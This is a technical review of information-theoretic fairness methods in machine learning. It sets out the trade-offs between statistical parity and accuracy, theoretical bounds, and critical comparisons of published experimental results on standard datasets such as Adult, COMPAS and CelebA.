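Many methods train a representation by rewarding information about the label, I(y;z), and penalising information about the group, I(z;s). Gupta and colleagues argue that these terms conflict whenever the label depends on the group. The chain rule shows how:

I(y;z) = I(y;z | s) + I(z;s) − I(z;s | y).

The first term on the right is the information z contains about the label among people in the same group. The second is the quantity the penalty is meant to reduce, but here it counts as a reward. The last term cancels the reward for group information that does not help to predict the label. If z stores only the label, the last term is zero, and the objective I(y;z) − β I(z;s) penalises the group information in z with a net weight of only β − 1, or rewards it if β is below 1.

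Gupta and colleagues therefore reward I(y;z | s) instead. During training, the network that predicts y from z also receives s, so group information in z does not improve its predictions. In their comparison on Adult, both objectives could reduce the parity gap, but the conditional one lost much less accuracy.

The conditional objective can also reward information that the finished classifier cannot use. Gupta and colleagues describe the extreme case, an exclusive-or. Suppose half of each group passes a test, and the positive labels go to members of A who passed and members of B who failed. The test result is independent of the group and, together with the group, determines the label. A representation that stores only the test result therefore has the highest possible value of the conditional objective, whatever β is. But without s, the test result gives no information about the label. Gupta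 and colleagues reply that such data need no fairness penalty, because the label is independent of the group, so a perfect classifier would satisfy parity anyway.

A milder version occurs in ordinary data. Suppose applicants are ranked within their own group, and the top 60% of A and the top 40% of B are suitable. Let z be an applicant's band within their group: the top 40%, the next 20% or the bottom 40%. Then z is independent of the group s, and z and s together determine the label y, so I(y;z | s) is 0.673 nats. Without s, only half the middle band is suitable, and I(y;z) is 0.555 nats. The conditional objective includes the other 0.118 nats even though a classifier given only z cannot use them.

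### How much task information parity allows

Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, ask how much a representation can reveal about the label under two limits: I(z;s) ≤ ε for fairness and I(z;x) ≤ r for compression. The encoding rate r caps how much of the input the representation retains. Their upper bound is

I(y;z) ≤ min{ H(y | s) + ε, H(y | x) + r }.

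The first part follows from the identity above because I(y;z | s) is at most H(y | s), I(z;s) is at most ε, and the subtracted term cannot be negative. The second part has the same proof with x in place of s.

With label rates of 60% and 40% and exact parity, the first part gives 0.673 nats. The label has 0.693 nats of entropy, so parity appears to cost only 0.020. Zamani and colleagues also give a sharper bound for exact parity:

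H(y) + Σ_y ∫₀¹ F_y(m) ln F_y(m) dm,

where F_y(m) is the share of the population in groups whose rate of label y is at least m. In this example, F is 1 up to m = 0.4, ½ from there to 0.6, and 0 above, for both labels. The result is 0.555 nats, exactly what the three rank bands achieve, so the true cost is 0.139 nats. A classifier that uses the bands has to guess the label of everyone in the middle 20%. It is wrong about half of them, or 10% of all applicants, which is also the minimum under Zhao and Gordon's bound.

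Zamani and colleagues also prove lower bounds by constructing representations that satisfy both limits. When r is large enough, one of these bounds is H(y) − H(s) + ε. It matches the upper bound if the label determines the group, as it does in their numerical examples. In the hiring example, an applicant's suitability does not determine their sex, and this lower bound is zero at exact parity, although 0.555 nats are attainable. Another lower bound, which holds for every r, is negative for any yes-or-no label.

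The analysis also lets the designer compute z from s, x and y, but a deployed classifier has no access to the label y. If z depends only on x, it cannot contain more information about y than about x, so I(y;z) is at most r, and the highest attainable value may be much lower.

Exact parity can make such a representation useless. Suppose again that the lender is in a city where 60% of group A and 40% of group B live in the north, but that its only input is the home district. If it approves a share u of northerners and v of southerners, the groups' approval rates are 0.6u + 0.4v and 0.4u + 0.6v. These are equal only if u = v, so the lender must ignore its only input. Zamani and colleagues prove more generally that this happens whenever x has as many values as s and the matrix of probabilities P(s | x) is invertible.

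*A limit on every output.* A limit on mutual information is a limit on an average, so z may still take a rare value that identifies someone's group with certainty. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, rule this out by requiring, for every value of z,

Σ_s [P(s | z) − P(s)]² / P(s) ≤ ε².

In the running example, the left-hand side is 0.04 for either decision, so ε would have to be at least 0.2. For small ε they approximate mutual information by a quadratic function, which reduces the design problem to finding the largest singular value of a matrix, the most by which it can stretch a vector. With two groups and a rate limit that does not bind, the solution is

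I(y;z) ≈ ½ ε² σ²,

where σ is the relevant singular value. Halving ε therefore divides the information about the label by four.

This version assumes that z depends only on x and that P(s | x) is invertible. With two groups, x can then take only two values, as in the lender's case, but a real application form has many more. The approximation also works only for a narrow range of ε. In the paper's numerical example, σ is 3.2 and ε goes up to 0.05, but above about 0.024 the proposed representation would need negative probabilities. At 0.024, it contains roughly 0.003 nats of information about the label.

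### A fixed penalty weight or a hard limit

Most of the methods described so far add λ · I(ŷ;s), or a bound on it, to the loss. The parity gap that remains for a given λ depends on the data. For a small gap,

I(ŷ;s) ≈ π(1 − π) gap² / [2p(1 − p)],

where p is the overall rate of positive predictions. Suppose that, close to parity, the ordinary loss falls by k nats for each unit by which the gap widens. The penalised objective is then lowest at

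gap ≈ k p(1 − p) / [λπ(1 − π)].

With λ = 1, k = 0.1, equally large groups and half of all predictions positive, the remaining gap is 0.10. If the label depends more strongly on the group and k is 0.2, the same weight leaves a gap of 0.20. If k is 0.1 but only 10% of predictions are positive, the gap is 0.036. No finite weight produces exact parity when k is positive, because near parity the penalty grows with the square of the gap, while the saving in loss grows in proportion to the gap.

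Song and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier methods, that no interpretable relationship connects the weight to a limit on unfairness. They set the limit ε directly and minimise

L + λ(C − ε),

where C is the estimate of mutual information and L is a loss that rewards keeping information about the input. The model's parameters move to lower this expression and λ moves to raise it, so the weight grows or shrinks until C is close to ε. If the model could represent any distribution, some weight would give the best solution within the limit. Neural networks offer no such guarantee, and if ε is too small for the network to reach, the weight keeps growing.

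For each of four limits, Song and colleagues compared one run of this method with the best of 25 runs with different fixed weights. The single run kept more information about the input. When they limited three fairness measures at once, doubling each fixed weight until its limit held took 12 times as much computation as learning the weights. The advantage is smaller for a developer who wants to see the whole trade-off, because one set of fixed-weight runs can serve many limits. Gupta and colleagues reduced the computation for such a set by changing the weight in small steps and briefly retraining from the previous model. Training 30 models this way took 780 passes through the data instead of 6,000.

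Even with a hard limit on C, the parity gap still depends on the group sizes and on the quality of the attribute decoder. A developer who needs a particular gap can constrain it directly, as the methods in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) do.

### Are the labels right?

All these losses in accuracy are measured against the recorded labels, on the assumption that those labels are the right standard. Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, object that researchers often cite biased labels as a reason to train fair models, then evaluate those models against the same labels. In their experiments, which varied the type and amount of bias, fairness often improved accuracy once the evaluation took the bias into account.

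Suppose half of each group is truly suitable, but recruiters wrongly rejected a fifth of the suitable applicants in group B and wrongly approved a fifth of the unsuitable ones in group A. The recorded approval rates are then 60% for group A and 40% for group B. A classifier that recognises true suitability satisfies parity, but it appears to be wrong about 10% of people because it disagrees with the recruiters' mistakes. If it reproduced the recruiters' decisions instead, it would appear perfect but actually be wrong about 10% of people. The apparent loss of accuracy from parity equals Zhao and Gordon's minimum and comes entirely from errors in the labels.

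The same recorded rates could also come from correct labels, in which case parity really would require those mistakes. The training data alone does not show which case applies. Even if the labels are biased, exact parity is the right correction only if the true rates are equal. If they were 55% and 45%, parity would overcorrect.

The kind of bias matters too. If recruiters had rejected suitable members of B at random, the recorded labels would still rank B's applicants correctly, and a lower threshold for B would find the right people. If they had rejected only suitable members with career breaks, a model trained on their decisions could reach parity by inviting other members of B and still reject the people the recruiters had misjudged. *How to Be Fair?* explains Wick and colleagues' results mathematically for biased labels and biased data selection, and finds cases where minimising a fairness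 measure does not lead to the fairest distribution. Wick and colleagues' evidence came from synthetic data. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the work, objected to this and to the proposed algorithm's assumption that the unlabelled data are fair.

Dutta and colleagues make a related argument, but they assume that the labels are correct and that the inputs are less informative about the disadvantaged group. In their example, half of each group is qualified, and qualified people in both groups score 4 on average in an exam. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Within each group, the scores of qualified and unqualified people each have a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate threshold is 2 for the advantaged group, which rejects 2.3% of its qualified people, and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, which rejects 6.7%. Lowering the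 disadvantaged group's threshold to 2 makes these rates equal but raises its overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%.

Dutta and colleagues prove that such a classifier always has an "ideal" distribution of scores on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. Here, that is a distribution in which unqualified members of the disadvantaged group also average 0. They conclude that accuracy on the biased data is the wrong measure. However, the theorem guarantees an ideal distribution whenever one group's labels are harder to separate, whatever the reason, so the existence of an ideal distribution is not evidence that the real data are biased. They also acknowledge that the ideal distribution may not be unique.

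Their theorem concerns equal opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates among qualified people. They say that the argument extends to statistical parity, but in this example the most accurate thresholds already accept exactly half of each group, so parity doesn't reduce accuracy. The change that achieves equal opportunity creates a parity gap of about 0.07.

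## Measured trade-offs between parity and accuracy

In published experiments, a mutual-information penalty can often remove much of the dependence on the group before accuracy falls by more than one or two percentage points. These experiments are much weaker evidence of which method is best, because many compare methods at different accuracies or against poorly tuned alternatives.

### How to compare methods fairly

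Suppose one method reaches 84% accuracy with a parity gap of 0.15, and another reaches 82% with a gap of 0.08. We can't tell from these two results which method is better, because the first might have reached 83% with a gap of 0.08 if it had been trained with a larger penalty weight. A fair comparison requires training each method many times with different penalty weights, then plotting accuracy against the parity gap on held-out data. The better method is the one with higher accuracy at the same gap, and it may not be the same method at small gaps as at large ones.

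A method that outputs a representation needs a further step, since the gap depends on the classifier that someone later builds on it. Gupta and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They train an encoder on the training set for each setting of the penalty weights.
2. They freeze the encoder, compute representations for the training and test sets, and rescale each component.
3. They train a new classifier on the training representations, with no fairness penalty.
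4. They measure its accuracy and parity gap on the test set. They repeat the classifier's training five times and record the average accuracy and the largest gap.

A single number, the ratio of two areas, summarises each method's whole curve. The first area is that of the region of parity gaps and accuracies that the method's models can satisfy, excluding any model that another beats on both measures. Accuracy counts only above the level reached by always guessing the most common label. The second is the area for an ideal classifier that starts from the true labels and changes as few as possible to reach each gap.

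The highest possible score is 1, but real classifiers score far lower. On Adult, a classifier that kept 85% accuracy even as the parity gap fell to zero would score only about 0.45.

### Representations tested with new classifiers

Gupta and colleagues applied this procedure to Adult, with gender as the attribute, and to Heritage Health, which has records of about 51,000 patients. The task on Heritage Health is to predict the Charlson index, an indicator of ten-year survival. Here the attribute is age, divided into nine groups, and the gap is the largest difference between any two groups.

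Three of the competing methods are adversarial. LAFTR trains its adversary on an objective close to the parity gap and handles only two groups. MaxEnt-ARL makes the adversary as uncertain as possible, and Adversarial Forgetting learns a mask that removes parts of the representation. The table gives the area scores for several kinds of new classifier:

| Method | Adult, neural network | Adult, support vector machine | Adult, random forest | Heritage Health, neural network |
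|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive estimate | 0.307 | 0.327 | 0.303 | 0.319 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.231 | 0.202 |
| Input decoder | 0.182 | 0.218 | 0.166 | 0.191 |
| LAFTR | 0.155 | 0.264 | 0.089 | – |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.087 | 0.114 | 0.025 | 0.156 |

The contrastive estimate, their own method, scored highest with every classifier on both datasets. On Adult, Song and colleagues' method was competitive at small parity gaps but recovered less accuracy when larger gaps were allowed, because its loose upper bound also penalises information unrelated to the group.

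LAFTR's score fell from 0.264 to 0.089 when a random forest replaced the support vector machine. One would expect this weakness from training against a single kind of decoder. Some adversarial representations produced larger gaps than a network trained without a fairness penalty.

Gupta and colleagues tried about 30 settings for their own method, 90 for Adversarial Forgetting and 10 each for LAFTR and MaxEnt-ARL. More settings give a method more chances of a good result. They also raise the area, because at any gap between those of two trained models, the calculation uses only the accuracy of the model with the smaller gap. Having few settings may have lowered the scores of LAFTR and MaxEnt-ARL, but the uneven numbers cannot explain why Adversarial Forgetting, which had the most settings, came last on Adult.

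### Penalising decisions or representations

Zheng and Li penalise both I(ŷ;s) and I(z;s), which let them test each penalty alone. They used Heritage Health, where the task was to predict whether the Charlson index is above zero, and UTKFace, a collection of about 23,000 face photographs, where the task was to predict age. They also trained a new decoder to recover the sensitive attribute from z. The gaps below are averages over pairs of groups:

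| Data, attribute and penalty | Accuracy | Average parity gap | Attribute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage Health, age: none | 83.1% | 0.266 | 29.2% |
| Heritage Health, age: I(z;s) only | 82.4% | 0.231 | 21.4% |
| Heritage Health, age: I(ŷ;s) only | 82.2% | 0.221 | 22.8% |
| Heritage Health, age: both | 82.0% | 0.216 | 21.0% |
| UTKFace, gender: none | 54.1% | 0.045 | 82.2% |
| UTKFace, gender: I(z;s) only | 54.8% | 0.048 | 63.1% |
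| UTKFace, gender: I(ŷ;s) only | 55.3% | 0.041 | 79.8% |
| UTKFace, gender: both | 54.5% | 0.042 | 61.4% |

The penalty on decisions left a smaller gap than the penalty on the representation in both of these settings and for gender on Heritage Health and race on UTKFace, with higher accuracy in three of the four. For gender on UTKFace, penalising only the representation made gender much harder to recover but left a slightly larger gap than no penalty. Penalising only the decisions left gender almost as easy to recover as with no penalty. A developer who controls the final classifier therefore gains little from penalising the representation, but one who shares the representation with others needs that penalty.

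Most of these differences are small. The UTKFace test set has about 4,600 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. For gender on Heritage Health, the gap fell from 0.016 to 0.009, but sampling error alone could be about 0.01.

Zheng and Li conclude that their full method surpasses all the competing ones, but they ran each competitor at a fixed penalty weight for each task. On Heritage Health with age as the attribute, adversarial training had a gap of 0.258 and no loss of accuracy, compared with their 0.216 and a loss of 1.2 percentage points. On Twitter data, where the task was to predict a user's age and the attribute was gender, the results were:

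| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.6% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial training | 86.9% | 0.129 |
| Both mutual-information penalties | 85.2% | 0.122 |

In both cases the method with the smaller gap also had the lower accuracy. A stronger adversary might have removed the difference or ruined the classifier. Zheng and Li report that raising the adversary's weight on Twitter from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced accuracy by about 30%. Testing weights between these two would have shown whether adversarial training could match their result.

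### What halving the mutual information achieves

Incremona and colleagues tested their smoothed soft counts on 50,000 synthetic records with two sensitive attributes, one binary and one three-valued. Neither attribute affects the label directly, but each correlates with an input that does. The training objective weights the ordinary loss by 1 − α and the mutual information by α, so α = 0.7 corresponds to a penalty weight λ of 2.3.

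The experiments compared two kinds of network against adversarial debiasing and two simpler methods, reweighting and reject-option classification. Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, so that label and group are statistically independent in the weighted data. Reject-option classification changes the trained classifier's uncertain decisions to favour the disadvantaged group.

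| Method | Mutual information (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, no penalty | 0.0229 | 79.2% |
| Small network, α = 0.7 | 0.0113 | 78.7% |
| Small network, α = 0.8 | 0.0107 | 77.4% |
| Transformer, α = 0.7 | 0.0112 | 78.9% |
| Transformer, α = 0.8 | 0.0099 | 77.6% |
| Adversarial debiasing, weight 0.7 | 0.0122 | 78.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing, weight 0.8 | 0.0105 | 78.2% |
| Reweighting | 0.0127 | 77.1% |
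| Reject-option classification | 0.0115 | 76.9% |

At α = 0.7, the penalty halved the mutual information and lowered the small network's accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. Mutual information grows roughly with the square of the parity gap, so halving the mutual information shrinks a typical gap by only about 30%.

Incremona and colleagues' nonlinear models beat reweighting and reject-option classification. But at the strongest setting, adversarial debiasing beat their small network on both measures, and the transformer's lower mutual information came with lower accuracy. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that the nonlinear models consistently outperform the alternatives.

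The small network has exactly the same mutual information, 0.0150 nats, and the same accuracy, 78.93%, for every α from 0.2 to 0.6. The published results for adversarial debiasing are also constant over this range. Yet the small network's scores did change with α. When Incremona and colleagues altered people's group membership in a separate test and redrew the inputs that depend on it, the average change in score fell from 0.335 at α = 0.2 to 0.232 at α = 0.6. It would be surprising if such different scores led to exactly the same number of correct decisions five times in a row.

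The clearest advantage over a search without gradients is speed. On 50,000 records, training the small network took 47 minutes, whereas a genetic algorithm took almost 15 hours.

### Large reductions and small groups

Monnier and colleagues reported the largest fall in mutual information. They trained an image classifier on CelebA to recognise blond, brown or black hair, and formed four groups by combining two of the dataset's labels: male or female, and chubby or not. At the strongest penalty, a weight of 100, the mutual information between predictions and groups fell by 96% and accuracy fell by 9.1%, with smaller losses of accuracy at weaker penalties.

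If all differences between groups shrank in proportion, a 96% fall in mutual information would leave them at about a fifth of their original size. The differences for the smallest group may have shrunk less. Non-chubby women outnumber chubby women by hundreds to one in CelebA, and each pass of training used 8,000 images. If the ratio were 300 to 1 and half the images showed non-chubby women, only about 13 of the 8,000 would show chubby women. Predictions for that group could therefore stay very different from those for other groups with little effect on the mutual information.

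Monnier and colleagues compared their penalty with Cho and colleagues' kernel-density method on Adult, using 20 groups defined by sex and race. They measured disparity by mutual information and by a summed gap, which is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. Strength is the penalty weight as a share of each method's own maximum.

| Method and strength | Accuracy | Summed gap | Mutual information |
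|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.6% | 1.10 | 0.0283 |
| Soft counts, 0.5 | 83.4% | 0.610 | 0.029 |
| Soft counts, 0.75 | 82.7% | 0.541 | 0.012 |
| Soft counts, 0.9 | 78.8% | 0.191 | 0.0045 |
| Kernel density, 0.5 | 76.0% | 0.021 | 0.32 |
| Kernel density, 0.75 | 67.6% | 0.086 | 0.035 |
| Kernel density, 0.9 | 60.2% | 0.081 | 0.0054 |

At each strength, soft counts give lower mutual information and kernel density gives a lower summed gap. The two measures can rank the methods differently because the summed gap counts every group equally, while mutual information weights groups by size. If the overall selection rate is 25% and a group with 0.1% of the population has a rate of 5%, that group adds 0.2 to the summed gap but only about 0.0001 nats to the mutual information.

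One row cannot be right, however. A summed gap of 0.021 means that every group's rate lies within 0.021 of the overall rate. Mutual information of 0.32 nats requires decisions with at least that much entropy, so the overall rate p must be between about 10% and 90%. The exponential Rényi mutual information, which is never below the ordinary kind, is then at most

0.021² / [p(1 − p)] ≤ 0.00044 / 0.09 ≈ 0.005 nats.

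The published value is about 65 times this limit. The mutual information is probably the incorrect figure. The classifier's accuracy of 76.0% is barely above the 75% from predicting a low income for everyone, which suggests that it rarely predicted a high income. Such a classifier would have a small summed gap and very little mutual information.

In the soft-count results, mutual information was slightly higher with the penalty at half strength than without it, even though the penalty is meant to reduce mutual information and the summed gap fell by 45%.

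The last two kernel-density models are less accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which would also give exact parity. They are therefore useless as classifiers, and their results probably reflect a failure in training more than a limit of kernel-density estimation. No two penalised models from the different methods have similar accuracy. The results still show that soft counts halved the summed gap with a loss of 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, and cut it by 83% with a loss of 5.8 points.

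### Other measures of dependence

Mutual information competes with several other measures that detect nonlinear dependence:

- Distance covariance, which Lee and colleagues use, measures whether people who are far apart in one variable also tend to be far apart in the other.
- The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) makes a similar comparison with kernels, functions that measure how alike two people are.
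- Maximal correlation is the highest correlation obtainable by transforming each variable separately.

For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, all three depend on the parity gap in a simple way. If π is one group's share and p the overall rate of positive decisions, then

squared distance covariance = 4π²(1 − π)² gap²,

squared maximal correlation = π(1 − π) gap² / [p(1 − p)].

HSIC with a kernel that is 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise equals the squared distance covariance. In the running example, the two formulas give 0.01 and 0.04, compared with 0.020 nats of mutual information. The second formula is also the formula for exponential Rényi mutual information.

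The measures differ more when one group is small. If the group with the 40% rate makes up 2% of the population, mutual information and squared maximal correlation fall to about a twelfth of their values for equal groups, while squared distance covariance falls to less than a hundredth. A penalty weight chosen for equal groups would therefore have almost no effect with distance covariance or this form of HSIC. Dividing distance covariance by the variables' distance variances, which gives distance correlation, removes the extra drop.

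With only two groups and two decisions, the choice of measure mostly changes how strongly a given penalty weight acts. The choice matters more with continuous scores and many groups. Incremona and colleagues note that kernel measures don't require an adversary but can require a lot of computation and be sensitive to the choice of kernel.

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* tests some of these penalties under a common protocol, taken from Han and colleagues' 2024 benchmark of in-training methods, the Fair Fairness Benchmark. With 2,500 training records from COMPAS and gender as the attribute, the gap on new people was 0.098 for HSIC, 0.136 for Kamishima and colleagues' Prejudice Remover, and 0.026 for a direct penalty on the difference between the groups' average scores. The direct penalty also had the smallest gap with race as the attribute. These results are not very surprising,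 since the direct penalty minimises the quantity that the test measures. Without the accuracies, the gaps do not show which penalty offers the best trade-off.

There is little evidence about which methods are stable across random seeds. Monnier and colleagues trained each model with five seeds but report only the means. Gupta and colleagues ran five repetitions, but these varied the final classifier, not the encoder. Penalties computed by counting should be more stable than adversarial debiasing because they don't train a second network. Cho and colleagues' kernel-density method was more stable than adversarial debiasing, but a mean over five seeds cannot confirm the same for counting penalties.

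### Parity that fails on new data

A network can reach parity on its training data by adjusting the scores of particular people, in ways that do not carry over to anyone else. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* defines the resulting error as the expected parity gap on a new sample minus the gap on the training sample. Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of people from the two groups in a training sample of n people. Let κ be the mutual information between the trained model and the sample's inputs and group labels. One of the paper's bounds is

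average error ≤ √( (n/2) · E[ (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))² ] · κ ).

The proof starts from how much one person can matter. Replacing a single person in the sample changes the gap by at most the sum in the inner brackets. The sum is smallest when the groups are equal and grows as one of them shrinks. The added 2s prevent division by zero if a group is missing. For large samples, the bound is approximately

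√(κ / 2n) / [π(1 − π)].

Suppose a model contains 1 nat of information about a sample of 2,500 people. The bound is then 0.06 for two equal groups, 0.09 if one group makes up 20% of the sample, and 0.72 if it makes up 2%. κ does not include the true labels because the parity gap does not depend on them.

For a network with thousands of weights, κ is impractical to estimate, so the paper also derives a computable version of the bound. Researchers pair people up and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. After training, they compare the parity gap among the chosen people with the gap among the others. If the difference between these gaps reveals the result of a coin toss, the model treats its training data differently from new data. The computable bound replaces κ with the mutual information between this difference and a coin toss.

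The researchers drew 21 samples for each training-set size and split each in 50 ways, for 1,050 runs per point. On COMPAS, every method had a larger gap on new people than in training, including ordinary training without a penalty. The difference between the two gaps was largest when there was little training data, and the computable bound rose and fell with that difference.

Some fairness penalties slightly reduced the discrepancy between the gap in training and the gap on new people, while others made it up to twice as large as in ordinary training. A model can become fairer even when this discrepancy grows. Suppose ordinary training gives a gap of 0.10 in training and 0.12 on new people, and a penalty reduces these to 0.01 and 0.05. The discrepancy doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, but the gap on new people, which is the one that matters, falls by more than half.

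The bound suggests a simple remedy, which is to draw half of every training batch from each group. These are the gaps on new people in COMPAS, with gender as the attribute:

| Penalty | 250 training records, ordinary and balanced batches | 2,500 training records, ordinary and balanced batches |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | 0.056, 0.042 | 0.026, 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101, 0.059 | 0.098, 0.008 |
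| Prejudice Remover | 0.128, 0.106 | 0.136, 0.126 |

The paper describes balancing as consistently reducing the gap by an order of magnitude. This is roughly true of the first two penalties with 2,500 records, but the Prejudice Remover's gap fell by only 7%. With race as the attribute, balancing reduced the gap for the first two penalties to about 30% of its former size.

It is also unclear whether balancing works by preventing overfitting. Overfitting should matter most in small samples, but balancing helped the first two penalties more in the larger sample. With ordinary batches, HSIC's gap was also nearly the same at both sample sizes, which suggests that the penalty was too weak. Balancing can strengthen it. If a fifth of the people are women, putting equal numbers of women and men in each batch makes the simple form of HSIC about 2.4 times as large for the same gap. A higher penalty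 weight might have had much the same effect.

A developer can detect overfitting without these bounds by measuring the gap on people who were not in the training data. If they use those people's data to choose the penalty weight, they need data from a different group of people for the final measurement.

### What the common datasets cannot show

Results on the same dataset are often not comparable between papers, because a smaller number may reflect only a different definition of the groups or the gap. On Adult, Gupta and colleagues use two groups, while Monnier and colleagues use eight in their main experiments and 20 in the comparison with kernel density. On Heritage Health, Gupta and colleagues report the largest gap between any two age groups, while Zheng and Li report an average over pairs.

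Adult also leaves little room to tell good methods apart. Predicting a low income for everyone is about 75% accurate, and an ordinary network is about 85% accurate. All useful methods therefore fall within a range of about ten percentage points, which is narrow enough that differences in tuning can matter as much as differences between penalties.

In most of these experiments, the test set is a random part of the same dataset as the training set. Such a test can detect overfitting, but it can't show how a model will behave in another place or period. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, so a gap measured on its test set is weak evidence about applicants today. Synthetic data let researchers control how the group affects the label, but the results then depend on the structure they chose.

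Many of the tasks involve predicting a characteristic, such as blond hair in a photograph or an income above $50,000, rather than making a decision about a person. Researchers can use these datasets to measure whether a penalty changes prediction rates and how much it reduces agreement with the labels. The datasets don't record how applicants respond to a lender's new policy or what happens to people after a model approves or rejects them.

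## What statistical parity leaves out

A classifier can satisfy statistical parity exactly and still treat one group badly, because parity only requires it to select the same proportion of each group, whoever those people are. Suppose 40% of the applicants in each of two groups are suitable. An employer interviews exactly the suitable applicants from group A and a random 40% of group B. The interview rates are equal, so the mutual information between decision and group is zero. But every suitable applicant in group A gets an interview, while a suitable applicant in group B has only a 40% chance of getting one.

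The results can then seem to justify worse treatment of group B. Everyone interviewed from group A turns out to be suitable, compared with 40% of those from group B. The employer, or a model trained on these results, could rate group B as weaker, although the groups are equally good. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to find the best ones. The same pattern can arise without ill intent when a classifier has little training data on one group, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

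Dwork and colleagues also describe a case in which the most talented students in one group go into engineering and those in a second group go into finance. An employer who recruits only from finance, at equal rates from each group, gets the strongest members of the second group and weaker members of the first. In a third case, an advertiser shows an advert to equal shares of two groups, but picks likely buyers in the first and unlikely buyers in the second. Seeing the advert reveals nothing about a person's group, but if the groups are equally large and their click rates are 50% and 1%, someone who clicks has a 98% chance of belonging to the first group.

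### Does training prevent careless selection?

*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, a 2022 defence of parity, replies that maximising accuracy subject to parity removes much of the problem. The penalised training objective does roughly this. In the hiring example, careful and random selection have the same mutual information, but random selection gets 48% of group B wrong, so the objective favours careful selection wherever the inputs make it possible.

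This reply does not cover a decision-maker who wants to select badly, and it is weak for small groups. If group B makes up 2% of applicants, a 48% error rate among its members adds less than one percentage point to the overall error, so learning to judge them well barely improves overall accuracy. The reply also fails when the inputs contain no information about who is suitable in group B, as in an earlier example.

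*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) adds the constraint of individual fairness, Dwork and colleagues' principle that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should have similar chances. The principle requires a measure of how similar two people are, and they acknowledge that finding one is among the hardest parts of their approach. Applying the principle only within each group would not rule out random selection in group B, because it gives every member the same 40% chance.

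Dwork and colleagues' method for combining parity with individual fairness therefore pairs members of group B with the most similar members of group A, using all of group A equally, and gives each person in B the average treatment of their matches. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are suitable, and the employer invites the suitable members of A to interview. The suitable members of B all have suitable matches, so they all get interviews. The remaining suitable members of A make up a third of the matches for unsuitable members of B, who each get a one-in-three chance of an interview. Group B's invitation rate is then 40% + 60%/3 = 60%, the same as group A's.

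### When to ignore differences in the label

Statistical parity rules out a perfect classifier when label rates differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues object that a perfect classifier is hardly discriminatory, since its predictions match the actual outcomes. For example, if a disease is twice as common in one group, an accurate test will refer a larger share of that group. Equal referral rates would mean missing cases in that group or referring healthy people in the other.

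The case for parity is strongest when the label is a poor guide to what people deserve. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the labels untrustworthy, as with the recruiters' mistaken judgements described earlier, and when a regulation or standard calls for equal rates. Dwork and colleagues add that qualifications may understate the potential of people who had less access to education or other resources. On this view, it makes sense to treat the strongest members of a disadvantaged group like the strongest members of the other group, even if their records differ.

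They also show that treating similar people alike can permit deliberate exclusion. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of the majority. A lender could show everyone with a low score a hostile advert that drives them away. This would treat similar people alike but exclude 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, a disparity that statistical parity rules out.

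### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Hardt and colleagues propose two criteria that take the label into account. Equal opportunity requires equal rates of positive predictions among people whose true label is positive:

I(ŷ;s | y = 1) = 0.

Equalised odds, the criterion that Xu calls separation, requires this among people with negative labels too:

I(ŷ;s | y) = 0.

The table applies the three measures to the examples above, with equally large groups and values in nats:

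| Classifier | I(ŷ;s) | I(ŷ;s given y = 1) | I(ŷ;s given y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% suitable in each group, random selection in B | 0 | 0.274 | 0.208 |
| 60% and 40% suitable, perfect predictions | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% suitable, B matched to A | 0 | 0 | 0.059 |

The conditional measures detect the random selection that parity misses, and a perfect classifier scores zero on both. But they are reliable only if the labels are. If the 60% and 40% come from biased recruiters, a classifier that copies all their decisions also scores zero.

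None of these measures accounts for how a disparity arose. Hardt and colleagues prove that criteria based only on the joint distribution of prediction, label and group cannot distinguish some situations that people might judge differently. Choosing a criterion therefore requires knowledge of the application as well as the data.

### What changes in training

With soft counts, a developer fills one table for each label, as Xu does, and equal opportunity needs only the table for positive labels. With an attribute decoder, the lower bound becomes

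I(ŷ;s | y = 1) ≥ H(s | y = 1) + E[ln q(s | ŷ) | y = 1].

Kang and colleagues, who propose this extension of InfoFair, therefore fit both the decoder and the density ratio on positive examples. But their printed objective averages the decoder's term over all examples, which does not match their derivation. They leave testing the extension to future work.

The entropy term changes too. With label rates of 60% and 40%, group A makes up 60% of the people with positive labels, so the entropy is 0.673 nats instead of 0.693. Using 0.693 would make a perfect classifier appear to have 0.020 nats of unwanted dependence.

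For equalised odds, the decoder needs both the prediction and the true label as inputs. Without the label, it could infer the label from an accurate prediction and then the group from the label, so the penalty would discourage accuracy. The label and the decoder are needed only during training.

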